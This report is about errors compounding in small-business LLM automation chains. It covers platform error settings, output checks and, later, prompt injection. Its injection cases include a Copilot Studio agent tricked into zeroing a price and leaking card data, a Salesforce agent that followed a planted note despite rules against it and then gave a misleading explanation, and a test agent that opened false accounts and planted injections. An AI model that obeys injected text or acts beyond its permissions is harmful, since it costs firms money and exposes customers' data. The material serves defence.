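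The factors of 17 and 4 are estimates of the extra work that results from poor coordination, based on records of what the agents wrote. They don't measure how much more often a group fails than one agent. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed on about 53% of the tasks on average, so no arrangement could have failed even twice as often. The factors of 17 and 4 also had no significant effect of their own on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

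The results for particular kinds of work are more useful to a business. On a set of common office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and groups of agents ranged from 11% below that rate to 6% above it. On planning tasks in which each move depended on the one before, every group did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. In one case, a single agent found a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent. These results are a reason not to divide a simple decision among several model steps, but they don't provide a multiplier for the hire firm's chain, whose three steps do different jobs in a fixed order.

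### Weighing errors by what they cost

A count of bad runs gives the same weight to a misspelt name in the customer sheet and a credit to the wrong account. The owner can compare them by multiplying the expected number of each wrong action by its average cost. The table uses the original accuracies and assumes that 60 messages a month call for a credit, and that one wrong row in ten contains a false end date that sends the driver on an unnecessary trip. The costs are invented and include staff time.

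| Wrong action | Number a month | Cost of each | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a mistake | 41 | $4 | $164 |
| Wrong row, no driver sent | 27 | $3 | $81 |
| Wrong row, driver sent | 3 | $120 | $360 |
| Credit missing or wrong | 5 | $50 | $250 |

The total is $855 a month. Three wasted trips and five faulty credits account for more than two thirds of it, although they are only eight of the 76 wrong actions. There are more wrong actions than bad runs because a single misreading in step B can spoil the reply, the row and the credit.

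Costs can also change which improvement is worth making. Suppose the owner could either make step C perfect or raise step B's accuracy from 95% to 97%. Either change would raise the product to about 0.92 and leave about 47 bad runs a month. But perfecting step C would save only about $46 a month, because C affects only the replies. Improving step B would save about $280 a month, because B also supplies the sheet, the driver and the credits.

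An average cost can hide a rare, large loss. If one reply in 6,000 contains a promise or an admission that costs the firm $5,000, the expected cost is $500 a month, more than the cost in any row of the table. The firm would see such a reply about once in ten months, so a sample of a few hundred messages would probably not include one. Because past runs won't give a reliable frequency for losses like this, the owner has to ask what the worst permitted action could cost.

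### Spread through shared records and loops

All of these estimates treat a run as finished when its last step is done, but a wrong value stays in the customer sheet, and every chain that reads the row can act on it. If step B puts wrong values in 30 rows a month and staff take an average of two months to notice each one, the sheet contains about 60 wrong rows at any time. If one chain texts the driver, another sends invoices and a third sends reminders, a single misreading could lead to three more wrong actions, even though every step in those three runs worked correctly. Measuring the accuracy of those chains on correct rows would not reveal the problem.

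An error can also return to the chain that made it. The reply to the generator customer confirms a credit on order 4417. If the customer writes back to ask when the money will arrive, the email program will probably quote that reply below the new message. Step B then reads the wrong order number again, this time in the firm's own reply. Three follow-up messages could turn one misreading into four bad runs. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier mistake arrives by email. The owner could reduce the risk by adding a fixed step that removes quoted text before the message reaches the model, but this would also remove context that some messages need.

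Whether errors in a loop die out or multiply depends on how quickly they spread and how quickly someone corrects them. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors in a group of connected agents grow in the early stages if β × ρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection, δ is the rate of correction, and ρ(A) is a number that summarises how the agents are connected. In a sequence with no loops, ρ(A) is zero, so an error can reach every later step but can't keep growing. A loop makes ρ(A) positive. In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached nearly all the agents in groups that were densely connected or organised around a central agent, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups.

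A small change in how many errors staff correct can determine whether errors decline or grow. Suppose the hire firm's chain writes a summary of each conversation in the customer sheet and reads the old summaries before it answers the next message. Suppose also that every 10 wrong summaries lead to four new ones each month. If staff correct five of every 10 each month, the number of wrong summaries shrinks by 10% a month. If they correct only three, it grows by 10% a month and triples within a year, even though the accuracy of the model steps hasn't changed.

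Agents that share a written memory face the same problem as chains that share a spreadsheet. Singh and Pawar didn't test such a system, but they recommend checking a value before it enters the memory, because a false entry reaches every agent that later reads it. At the hire firm, that check would come just before the chain writes step B's order number and dates to the customer sheet.

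## Checking outputs between steps

The hire firm has to build that check itself, because an automation platform tests only whether each step completed. According to Zapier's *Review run statuses in Zaps*, a run counts as successful if every step completed without issues. Zapier would therefore show a check mark next to the run that credited order 4417.

Zapier detects when a step breaks. For instance, if a chain tries to post a Slack message with no text, the run ends in an error because Slack requires text. Zapier also turns a chain off if 95% of its runs over seven days end in errors. But the hire firm's chain could misread every order number for a week without producing an error.

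Some breakdowns look like successes too. Zapier uses the response code from the other app to determine whether an action worked, so an app that reports success when it has failed leaves no error in the history. Similarly, if step A gives an injury report a label that none of the chain's paths handles, Zapier marks each path as filtered and the run as successful, and nobody answers the customer. In n8n, a run that handles several messages at once can also fail silently. If it picks up five emails and the builder has referred to the sender's name inside a component attached to the model step, n8n uses the first name for all five, according to its *Structured Output Parser* page.

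### What an output format guarantees

The easiest protection to add is an enforced output format, which fixes the names and types of the fields a model step must return. Tang and colleagues counted 8,849 model set-ups in public n8n workflows, and at least a quarter had a component for this, called an output parser.

In n8n, a builder can define the output format by pasting in an example answer. n8n takes the field names and types from the example and ignores the values. If the example has order number "4471" and amount 80, the parser checks only that the order number is text and the amount is a number. It would accept order number "4417" even if the firm never issued that order, and it would accept an amount of minus 80.

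A format can also cause mistakes. n8n treats every field in the pasted example as mandatory, so step B has to return an amount even when a customer only asks about opening hours. It may return zero or pick up a price from an old email quoted below the question. The builder can avoid this by writing the format by hand in JSON Schema, a standard way of describing data, and allowing an empty value. JSON Schema can also restrict a label to a fixed list or set a maximum amount.

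When an output doesn't fit the format, n8n's *Auto-fixing Output Parser* can send it to another language model for repair. This is useful if the first model left out a bracket, but if it left out the amount, the second model may make up a number to fit the format. The platform then misses an error it would otherwise have caught. Order 4417 would never reach the repair step, because its format was correct.

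Output formats give less protection around agent steps. n8n warns in *Common issues* that parsing output into a set format is often unreliable with agents, and recommends a separate, plain model step to put the agent's answer into fields. That step has its own error rate, and it runs too late to stop the agent's actions. An agent with an email tool may have written to the customer before it returns its final answer.

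### Error settings that hide a failure

Every major platform lets the builder decide what happens when a step fails. These settings keep a chain running when a service is briefly unavailable, but some also hide the failure.

Suppose the customer sheet doesn't respond when the hire firm's chain looks up an order. n8n's *Work with nodes* gives three options for a failed step: stop the whole workflow, continue with the last valid data, or continue and pass on the error information for a later step to handle. If the builder chooses the second, the next step may receive the data from before the lookup, and step C could write a reply about an order that the lookup never found.

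A lookup can also work properly and find no match. n8n's Always Output Data setting makes the step return an empty item in that case. One reply in the n8n forum thread *How to handle errors in multi-step n8n workflows?* recommends the setting for database steps, since the workflow would otherwise stop when there are no records. The advice is sound if the next step tests for an empty result. Without that test, the chain may overwrite a customer's hire date with a blank. In Zapier, later steps still run by default after a search finds nothing, and they fail only if they need a required field from the search.

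n8n users can also set up a separate error workflow, which might email the owner when something breaks. n8n's *Handle errors gracefully* explains that it starts only when a run fails. A wrong order number doesn't start it, and neither should a broken step that the builder has told to continue. The builder can get around this with a Stop And Error step, which makes a run fail under conditions the builder chooses. If a check finds that the order belongs to another customer, this step stops the run and sets off the alert.

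Make offers five ways to handle an error, and Make's *Quick error handling reference* gives the status that each one leaves behind.

| Error handler | What happens after a step fails | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Make drops this message and processes the next one | success |
| Resume | The message continues with substitute values that the builder chose | success |
| Commit | The run stops and Make keeps the changes so far | success |
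| Break | Make stores the rest of the run so that it can finish later | warning |
| Rollback | The run stops and Make reverses the changes it can | error |

With Ignore, a customer whose email breaks step B never gets an answer, and the history shows a success. With Resume, a substitute amount of zero would pass the $100 filter. Rollback is the default unless the owner has allowed Make to store incomplete runs. It is the most visible of the five handlers, but Make's *Overview of error handling* explains that it works only in modules that support transactions, most of which are databases, so it can't recall an email.

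By default, Make switches off a scheduled chain after three errors in a row. Storing incomplete runs has the side effect of turning errors into warnings, after which Make keeps the chain running. If the storage fills up, Make stops the chain, unless the owner has enabled a setting called "data loss", in which case Make discards the runs that don't fit and carries on.

On Zapier, an error handler is a second path that runs when a step breaks. According to Zapier's *Set up custom error handling*, Zapier sends no error email when the handler runs, and the broken step no longer counts towards the error rate that can switch the chain off. If the handler begins with a filter and the error message doesn't match it, the handler does nothing, yet Zapier still labels the error "handled". The handler's first action should therefore be an alert to staff, placed before any filter.

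Power Automate stops a flow when an action fails, but the builder can set a later action to run after a failure, as Microsoft's *Error handling* describes. In *3 Power Automate Error-Handling Patterns You Must Know*, Devaney built a flow in which one action failed on purpose and the next handled the failure, and Power Automate reported the run as successful. To correct that status, the builder has to add a Terminate action, which ends the flow with a status the builder chooses.

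### Retries that repeat an action

Retrying suits temporary faults, such as an overloaded service. n8n can rerun a failed step. Power Automate can wait longer before each new attempt, for example one minute, then two, then four. Make's *Break error handler* can finish a stored run automatically, and the owner can set the number of attempts and the delay between them.

A retry can repeat an action that already worked if the confirmation was lost. Suppose the payment service credits the generator customer $80 and the connection then drops. The platform treats the step as failed and tries again, so the customer receives $160. UiPath, another automation company, advises its customers to use retries only for operations that can run more than once without creating duplicates. Looking up an order is one such operation. Sending an email or issuing a credit usually isn't, unless the other service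 uses a reference number to detect and ignore repeated requests.

Replaying a run by hand carries the same risk on a larger scale. Zapier lets the user replay either the failed steps or the entire run, which repeats the steps that succeeded too. If only the update to the customer sheet had failed, replaying the entire run would send another reply and issue another credit. The model steps would also run again, so the second reply might not agree with the first. Recovering a duplicate credit would fall under the firm's repair plan.

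A model step has no outside effect, so repeating it is safer, but retrying until the output passes a check carries a risk. If step B invents an order number and the check rejects it, a second attempt may find the right number or may guess one that happens to exist. Retry and error-path settings can also interfere with each other. In *How can I make the node to go to error output only*, a user of n8n version 1.88.0 reported that a step with both settings went straight to the error path after its first failure. The builder can quickly check whether the settings work together by breaking a step on purpose in a test copy of the chain.

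### Checks from the cheapest to the most expensive

The checks below examine an output's content as well as its form. The cheapest costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It compares each value with a list or range. For example, step A's label must be one that the chain handles, the amount must lie between $0 and $100, and the end of a hire can't come before its start. These rules would stop a credit of minus $80, but they would miss a credit of $80 that should have been $8, or order number 4471 in place of 4417.

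The builder can also require that extracted text appear in the source. If step B returns an order number that isn't in the email, the model has probably invented it. This check would still pass order 4417, because the customer mentioned both orders. It can also stop correct answers, such as the $80 credit for the customer who wrote that the firm had charged $40 for each of two days but never typed "80". A better check has step B return both the amount and the sentence it relied on, and a fixed step then confirms that the sentence is in the email. The model may still have misunderstood the sentence. The fixed step also has to ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, or it will stop many good messages.

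Comparing the output with existing records takes more work, since the chain needs access to the order system and someone has to keep the records up to date. It is the first check on this list that could catch the mix-up between the two orders. Checking that the order belongs to the sender would miss it, because both orders belong to the same customer. Checking whether the equipment has come back would stop the credit, because the records show that the machine on order 4417 is still on site. This works only if the yard records returns promptly and the chain can't edit the record used for comparison. If step B wrote a false end date to the customer sheet last week, checking this week's message against the same sheet would seem to confirm that date.

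Letting the model answer "don't know" is easy to set up, but staff then have to spend time on the messages it leaves unresolved. The builder adds "unclear" to step A's list of labels, allows step B to leave a field empty, and sends messages with either result to a person. The two-order email is a good candidate for this. Models differ greatly in whether they use the option.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models, uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The firm's tests in autumn 2026 found large differences between leading models.

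A low rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers, and it can come with many more unanswered questions. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so it is wrong on 6% of all questions. Another answers 60% correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest, so it is wrong on 4% but declines to answer 36%, which the hire firm's staff would have to handle. Recalling facts also differs from reading an order number in an email. The differences between models are still a good reason to compare several on the hire firm's own messages, including some where the right answer is "unclear". An "unclear" option may do little with a model that tends to guess, and it can't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

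The most expensive automatic check is a second model that acts as a judge, because every message needs another model call, which also adds time. The judge receives the customer's email and step B's fields, and checks whether the email supports each field. It must have the original email, because with only the finished reply it can check whether the reply makes sense but not whether it is true. That is how the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's experiment approved an explanation based on a false figure. With the email, a judge can catch mistakes that are hard to express as a rule, such as a reply that promises a refund the customer didn't ask for.

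The main weakness of using a model as a judge is that it can make the same mistake as the model it checks. The judge may well misread an email that step B misread, particularly if both use the same model. In the earlier example of 600 messages, 21 ordinary messages and 32 with several orders led to bad runs. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the mistakes in ordinary messages but only half of those in messages with several orders. It would catch about 35 of the 53, and 16 of the 18 it missed would affect customers with several orders. A judge from another company may make different mistakes, but it still has to interpret the same ambiguous sentence. It also reads the rest of the email, including any instructions the sender has aimed at the judge.

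### Checks in n8n's public invoice template

Public template #7773 on n8n, which Tang and colleagues chose as a case study, combines several of these checks. It records invoices and payments in Notion, an online service for notes and databases. A user uploads an invoice through Slack, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image into text, and a Claude model extracts fields such as the vendor, the invoice number and the amounts.

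Tang and colleagues describe how a chain processes the model's answer before it reaches the database. A code step removes stray formatting, finds the block of data, parses it and standardizes the numbers. The chain then looks for duplicates among the invoices it is processing and sends those marked for removal to an archive. It searches Notion for records that match the remaining invoices and uses the result to choose the next action.

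ScraperNode's *Automated invoice payment tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*, a copy of the template's description, gives the rules for this search. The chain searches first by invoice number, optionally with the currency or vendor, and falls back on the total and the dates. It can then create an invoice marked as unpaid, partly paid or fully paid, add a payment to an existing invoice, or mark an existing invoice as paid. A person decides in Slack if the currencies differ, the payment exceeds the amount owed or the match is ambiguous.

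This is much more protection than the hire firm's chain has. But suppose a vendor's invoice has a subtotal of $1,860, with no tax or discount, and the OCR software reads it as $1,360. The model correctly copies $1,360 from that text. The answer parses, the invoice isn't a duplicate, and Notion has no earlier record of it, so the chain creates a new unpaid invoice for $1,360. Notion calculates the total from the stored subtotal, discount and tax, so the total matches the misread subtotal.

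The mistake may be discovered later. If the firm pays the correct $1,860 and uploads the receipt, the payment exceeds the recorded total and the chain flags it for a person to review. If the firm relies on Notion and pays $1,360, no step in the chain will catch the error, and the vendor will have to ask for the other $500.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the template's checks deal mainly with malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous outputs, and don't establish that an output matches the original invoice. Human review in Slack only partly solves this problem, because the chain sends the reviewer only cases it has already flagged as doubtful. According to ScraperNode, the Slack message shows the earlier payments, the new receipt and the resulting total. A reviewer who looks only at those numbers is checking the extracted figures against each other.

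The builder could add a step that compares the total printed on the invoice with the one Notion calculates. That would catch the misread subtotal if the OCR software read the printed total correctly. It wouldn't catch a vendor who charged too much, since the two totals can still match. To catch overcharging, the chain needs a record from outside the invoice, such as the purchase order.

### How many errors get past a check

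Without checks, the hire firm has about 58 bad runs a month and 542 good ones. Suppose the owner adds checks before the first outside action, and together they catch 70% of the bad runs and wrongly stop 2% of the good ones.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for a person | 41 | 11 | 52 |
| Allowed to continue | 17 | 531 | 548 |

The share of bad runs among those that continue falls from nearly 10% to about 3%. Staff have 52 messages to review, or two or three each working day, and about four in five contain a mistake. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes a little over four hours a month.

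The 52 messages must reach a person. On Zapier, a separate path can send them to a staff inbox. A filter is the more obvious way to build the check, but it would leave eleven customers without a reply even though the chain had interpreted their messages correctly. If the check comes after the chain has updated the customer sheet, the older chain may already have texted the driver.

If another check with the same rates caught 70% of the remaining 17 bad runs, about five would get through and the number of held messages would rise to about 74. But if it missed the same bad runs as the other checks, all 17 would still get through and staff would have about 11 more good messages to release. A comparison with the order records is therefore likely to help more than a second judge, because it uses information that the email doesn't contain.

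A check's catch rate is also a poor guide to how much money it saves. In the earlier estimate, mistakes cost the firm $855 a month. A check that caught 70% of every kind of wrong action would save about $600 of that. One that caught only the three wasted driver trips and the five faulty credits would save $610, although it would miss the other 68 wrong actions. The owner could start with two rules, one that compares each credit with the order record and one that holds any change to a hire's end date until the yard has recorded the return.

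## Finding where a stranger's text can give the model orders

Those two rules would stop many accidents, but someone who wants money from the hire firm can deliberately write an email that produces a wrong answer. A customer who confuses two order numbers usually does so once, while an attacker can read the chain's reply, change the wording and try again.

Prompt injection can start wherever outside text reaches a model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, describes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into a chat window or input field. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, a document, an email or a support ticket. An attack through the hire firm's inbox would be indirect.

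### How a sentence in an email becomes an instruction

When an email arrives, the platform builds a prompt for step B by pasting the body of the email after the owner's instructions, then sends everything to the model as one piece of text. The model bases each token of its reply on all the text before it, including the email, so it may follow a sentence in the email that reads like an instruction about the amount. The platform then passes on the resulting number like any other.

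The sender doesn't need to see the owner's instructions, because most chains that handle customer email ask for much the same things. Staff may not see the injected sentence, since white text on a white background is invisible in an email program but can still reach the model. Job applicants already use this trick, according to Willison (2026) in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a programmer's running record of such attacks.

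To separate the parts of a prompt, AI companies put markers around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own reasoning, and train the model to treat each part differently. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models relied more on a passage's style than on its markers, so text written like a model's private reasoning could pass for it. Rewriting the attacks in another style cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%, even though the meaning stayed the same and a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

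### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language for sending commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a name field, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will carry it out. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can't treat any of that text as a command.

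David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no separate place to put the email. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or label the email as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way SQL injection can be.

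David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. The customer with the generator can't issue a credit from the hire firm's account, but the chain can, and the customer can send it text. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. David C advises against using a model where a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

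This argument is about guarantees, so the owner can't use it to estimate how often an attack will work. AI companies have made their models much harder to fool since it appeared. But a parameterised query also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and training a model doesn't guarantee that. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without adding this protection. David C fears the same pattern as businesses add language models to most of their software.

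### How injected text travels through a chain

All three of the hire firm's model steps receive the email, so one message can target all three. It could lead step A to label the message as a refund request, step B to give $100 as the amount, and step C to confirm the credit. The $100 filter would let that amount through. The earlier estimate of 58 bad runs a month covers only accidental mistakes, so it can't be used to predict how often an attack will succeed.

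Suppose the owner stops sending the email to step C and passes on only step B's order number. A stranger's instructions can still reach step C if the order number can be any text, as it can with the n8n parser described earlier. The field could hold a sentence of instructions instead of "4471". Step C's prompt would present that sentence as an order number from the firm's own chain, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it, so the text would be more trusted after passing through step B.

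The type of field determines how much an attacker can pass through it. If the field accepts only four digits, an attacker can supply a wrong order number but not a sentence. Step A's label must come from a short list, so an attacker can only cause a wrong choice. Free-text fields, such as a summary of the customer's request, can carry almost anything, so the owner should look for them first.

Injected text can also stay in a record until another chain reads it, which is known as stored injection. Suppose the hire firm copies customers' delivery notes from a web form into the customer sheet. Every Friday, a model step in a separate chain reads the sheet and writes reminders to everyone whose equipment is due back. A note that a customer submits on Monday enters the Friday prompt alongside other customers' details. If the note contains instructions, the model may follow them in emails to other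 customers. The run history will show that a schedule started the chain, so staff looking for the cause may not think to check a form from four days earlier.

The security company Reco tested this kind of attack on an agent for Salesforce, a widely used customer database. It planted a false internal note in a potential customer's record. The agent, which used Anthropic's Fable model, was explicitly told to treat text in records as data and to flag any orders it found there. But it followed the note and searched for another company's deals, which had nothing to do with the user's request. The agent explained the search as a way to avoid a clash with an existing deal, so the user had little reason to be suspicious. The test shows that a clear instruction to ignore such text isn't enough, though one success by a security vendor can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

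Injected text can copy itself. Willison reports that in July 2026 Håkon Måløy demonstrated an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot change the document it was writing and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used the new document as a source could spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but had not found a fix for the whole class of attack. The same thing would happen at the hire firm if a reply repeated the injected text and the email program then quoted that reply below the customer's next message.

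### The hire firm's entry points

The map shows where outsiders' text enters the firm. To assess the risk of prompt injection, the owner also needs to know which of that text reaches a model, and what changes to the chain would let the rest reach one.

| Text | Who can write it | Does it reach a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an email, including any hidden text | anyone with the address | Yes, in steps A, B and C |
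| Earlier messages quoted below it | the sender, who can edit the quotation | Yes, as part of the body |
| Order number from step B | the sender, if B copies or follows the email | Yes, in step C |
| Subject line and sender's name | the sender | Only if someone maps them into a prompt |
| Attachments and their file names | the sender | Only if someone adds a step that reads them |
| Notes in the customer sheet | customers, through a form or staff who paste their words | Only if a model step reads the sheet |
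| Web pages | whoever runs or can post on the site | Only if the firm adds an agent that browses |

Quoted messages need particular care because a sender can forge them. A sender can ask when a credit will arrive and put below the question an invented earlier reply from the firm promising it. The reply looks like a commitment by the firm, and a model that reads only the email cannot tell that the firm never sent it. A fixed step could compare the quotation with the firm's sent mail.

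The last four rows need rechecking after every change to the chain. For example, mapping the subject line into step A's prompt to improve its sorting also adds an entry point, even though the editor shows no new step.

### The design faults behind a free trip

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the security company built a travel agent with Microsoft's no-code tool and then attacked it. The agent could create, look up and change bookings and quote prices for extras, with no person involved. Tenable stored invented customers and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists, and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

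The agent refused to list its tools when the researchers first asked. They reworded the request using a variation on a known injection, and it listed every action it could take. They then asked for several bookings by number and received other customers' card details. Finally, they used an injection to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

The card leak came from how Tenable had connected the agent to its records. Tenable had chosen an action that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to restrict customers to their own bookings. But the agent could perform any number of lookups, and it accepted any booking number without checking who had made the booking. The numbers were easy to guess. Card details were stored in the same list as travel dates, so each lookup returned both. This part of the attack needed only a plain request, not an injection.

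The free trip came from the agent's permission to edit bookings. Customers needed to change their dates and the number of guests, so Tenable gave the agent an action that updates a booking. That action could change every field in the record, including the price. The written instructions were the only safeguard against a customer changing the price, and the model didn't follow them.

The data was fake, and Tenable sells products for finding this kind of weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how common such agents are. But the mistakes are easy to make. A more resistant model might have refused to set the price to zero, but it still couldn't have reliably told whose booking was whose. The hire firm's chain has a similar gap, because it updates the order whose number step B returns without checking that the order belongs to the sender. The owner can limit what a misled step can reach by narrowing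 the chain's permissions.

### Known attacks and vulnerable templates

Fendley and colleagues found eight hijackable n8n templates among 9,154, which is a confirmed minimum. They counted a template only when they had a working attack that caused real harm from start to finish and had not been publicly disclosed before, so a template they didn't count may still be unsafe. The 9,154 also include every public template, with or without a language model. The owner therefore can't read the result as a one-in-a-thousand risk for a chain like the hire firm's.

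The attack on Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, is the clearest real case from 2026. According to Willison, Cline used a model to sort problem reports that anyone could submit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The prompt included each report's title, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that a suitable title could make the model install software of the attacker's choice. The sorting workflow had no access to the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly workflow that used them. An attacker could therefore plant a file through the sorting workflow and steal the passwords from the nightly one.

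Khan reported the problem, but Cline was slow to respond, and an unknown attacker published a tampered version of Cline's product. The damage was light because the tampered version only installed another AI program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The structure was similar to the hire firm's. A sorting step with little power of its own gave a stranger a way into a more powerful chain through storage that both used.

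Some attackers are now AI agents. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with their safety filters off and internet access allowed. One agent mistook a real software project for part of its test. Willison recounts that it opened false accounts, emailed the people who ran the project, and hid an injection in a problem report to target other coding agents. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are also developing tools to attack AI agents with such injections.

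Many of the other well-known cases are flaws that researchers found before any known criminal use. In one, a single email could make the AI features of the email program Superhuman send dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. The program's maker has since fixed the flaw. Office automation chains at small firms hardly appear in the public record, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a firm that lost $80 to an injected email would probably record it as an ordinary credit.

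### How well current models resist

A public challenge in 2026 closely resembled the hire firm's situation. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate was probably below one in 2,000, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

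The hire firm can't assume the same protection. Irarrázaval could tell the assistant never to reveal the secret or run commands in response to an email, but the hire firm wants its chain to issue credits in response to emails. An attacker therefore only needs to influence a decision the model is supposed to make. Some of the 2,000 were probably curious amateurs with less to gain than a thief.

Broader figures come from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm, with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% with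 15. For the earlier Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

Attack success rates vary widely with the type of work. After 15 tries, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used tools as an office agent would. The tool-use figure is the closest to the hire firm's work, but a plain model step receives the email inside its prompt, while an agent usually receives it as the result of a tool, and this difference can matter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside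 content.

A low success rate for known attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 tries at 2.0% when the model came out in July, and reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. By September, the published results included 670 more attacks, and the Gray Swan figure for the same model was 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained a model to invent attacks because its latest models did so well on the common tests that the results were no longer very informative.

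Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable to an attacker that could adapt than to a fixed set of coding attacks, to which it had seemed almost immune. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 tries at each scenario against newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded on 9.26% of its tries and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a separate detector for injected text, the success rate fell to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target this well or get so many tries.

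### The cheaper models

Small firms often choose a cheap model for routine work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends its smallest model for summaries, sorting and live customer support, which covers most of what the hire firm's chain does. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it is the Haiku most resistant to hidden commands so far. It largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, but was weaker than the current Sonnet and Opus on the Gray Swan test. Most of its remaining weakness appeared when it controlled a computer through the screen, which the hire firm's chain doesn't do.

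More expensive models aren't reliably more resistant to injection. In the test with 200 tries per scenario, attacks on the mid-priced Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 0.3% of tries and in 7 of the 40 scenarios, far fewer than for the larger Fable 5.1. Resistance to injection is also separate from a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test but refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison.

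Cost is a poor reason for a firm of this size to accept a weaker model. Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives the model's price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The hire firm makes 1,800 model calls a month. If each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the monthly bill is about 72 cents when the firm pays the AI company directly. A model that costs ten times as much would add less than $7 a month, compared with the $100 that one successful attack could take.

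The age of the model may matter more than its price. A chain can run for years on the model its builder first chose. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers got past Opus 4.5, then one of the most resistant models available, 33.6% of the time within ten tries. The figure for Fable 5.1 in another test was 0.7%. The attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to justify checking which model each step uses.

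### What repeated attempts add

A low success rate protects the firm only if attackers don't try often. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, an attacker who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per try, that chance is about 18%.

The chance that the model resists every attack shrinks with each attempt, just as the chance of a flawless run shrinks with each step added to a chain. If 200 attack emails arrived in one month, they would be a third of the firm's incoming mail and someone would probably notice. Spread over a year, they would come to fewer than four a week and be easier to miss.

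We can compare the formula with published test results. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and describe a model controlling a computer through the screen, without extra safeguards.

| Model | Success with one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
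| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

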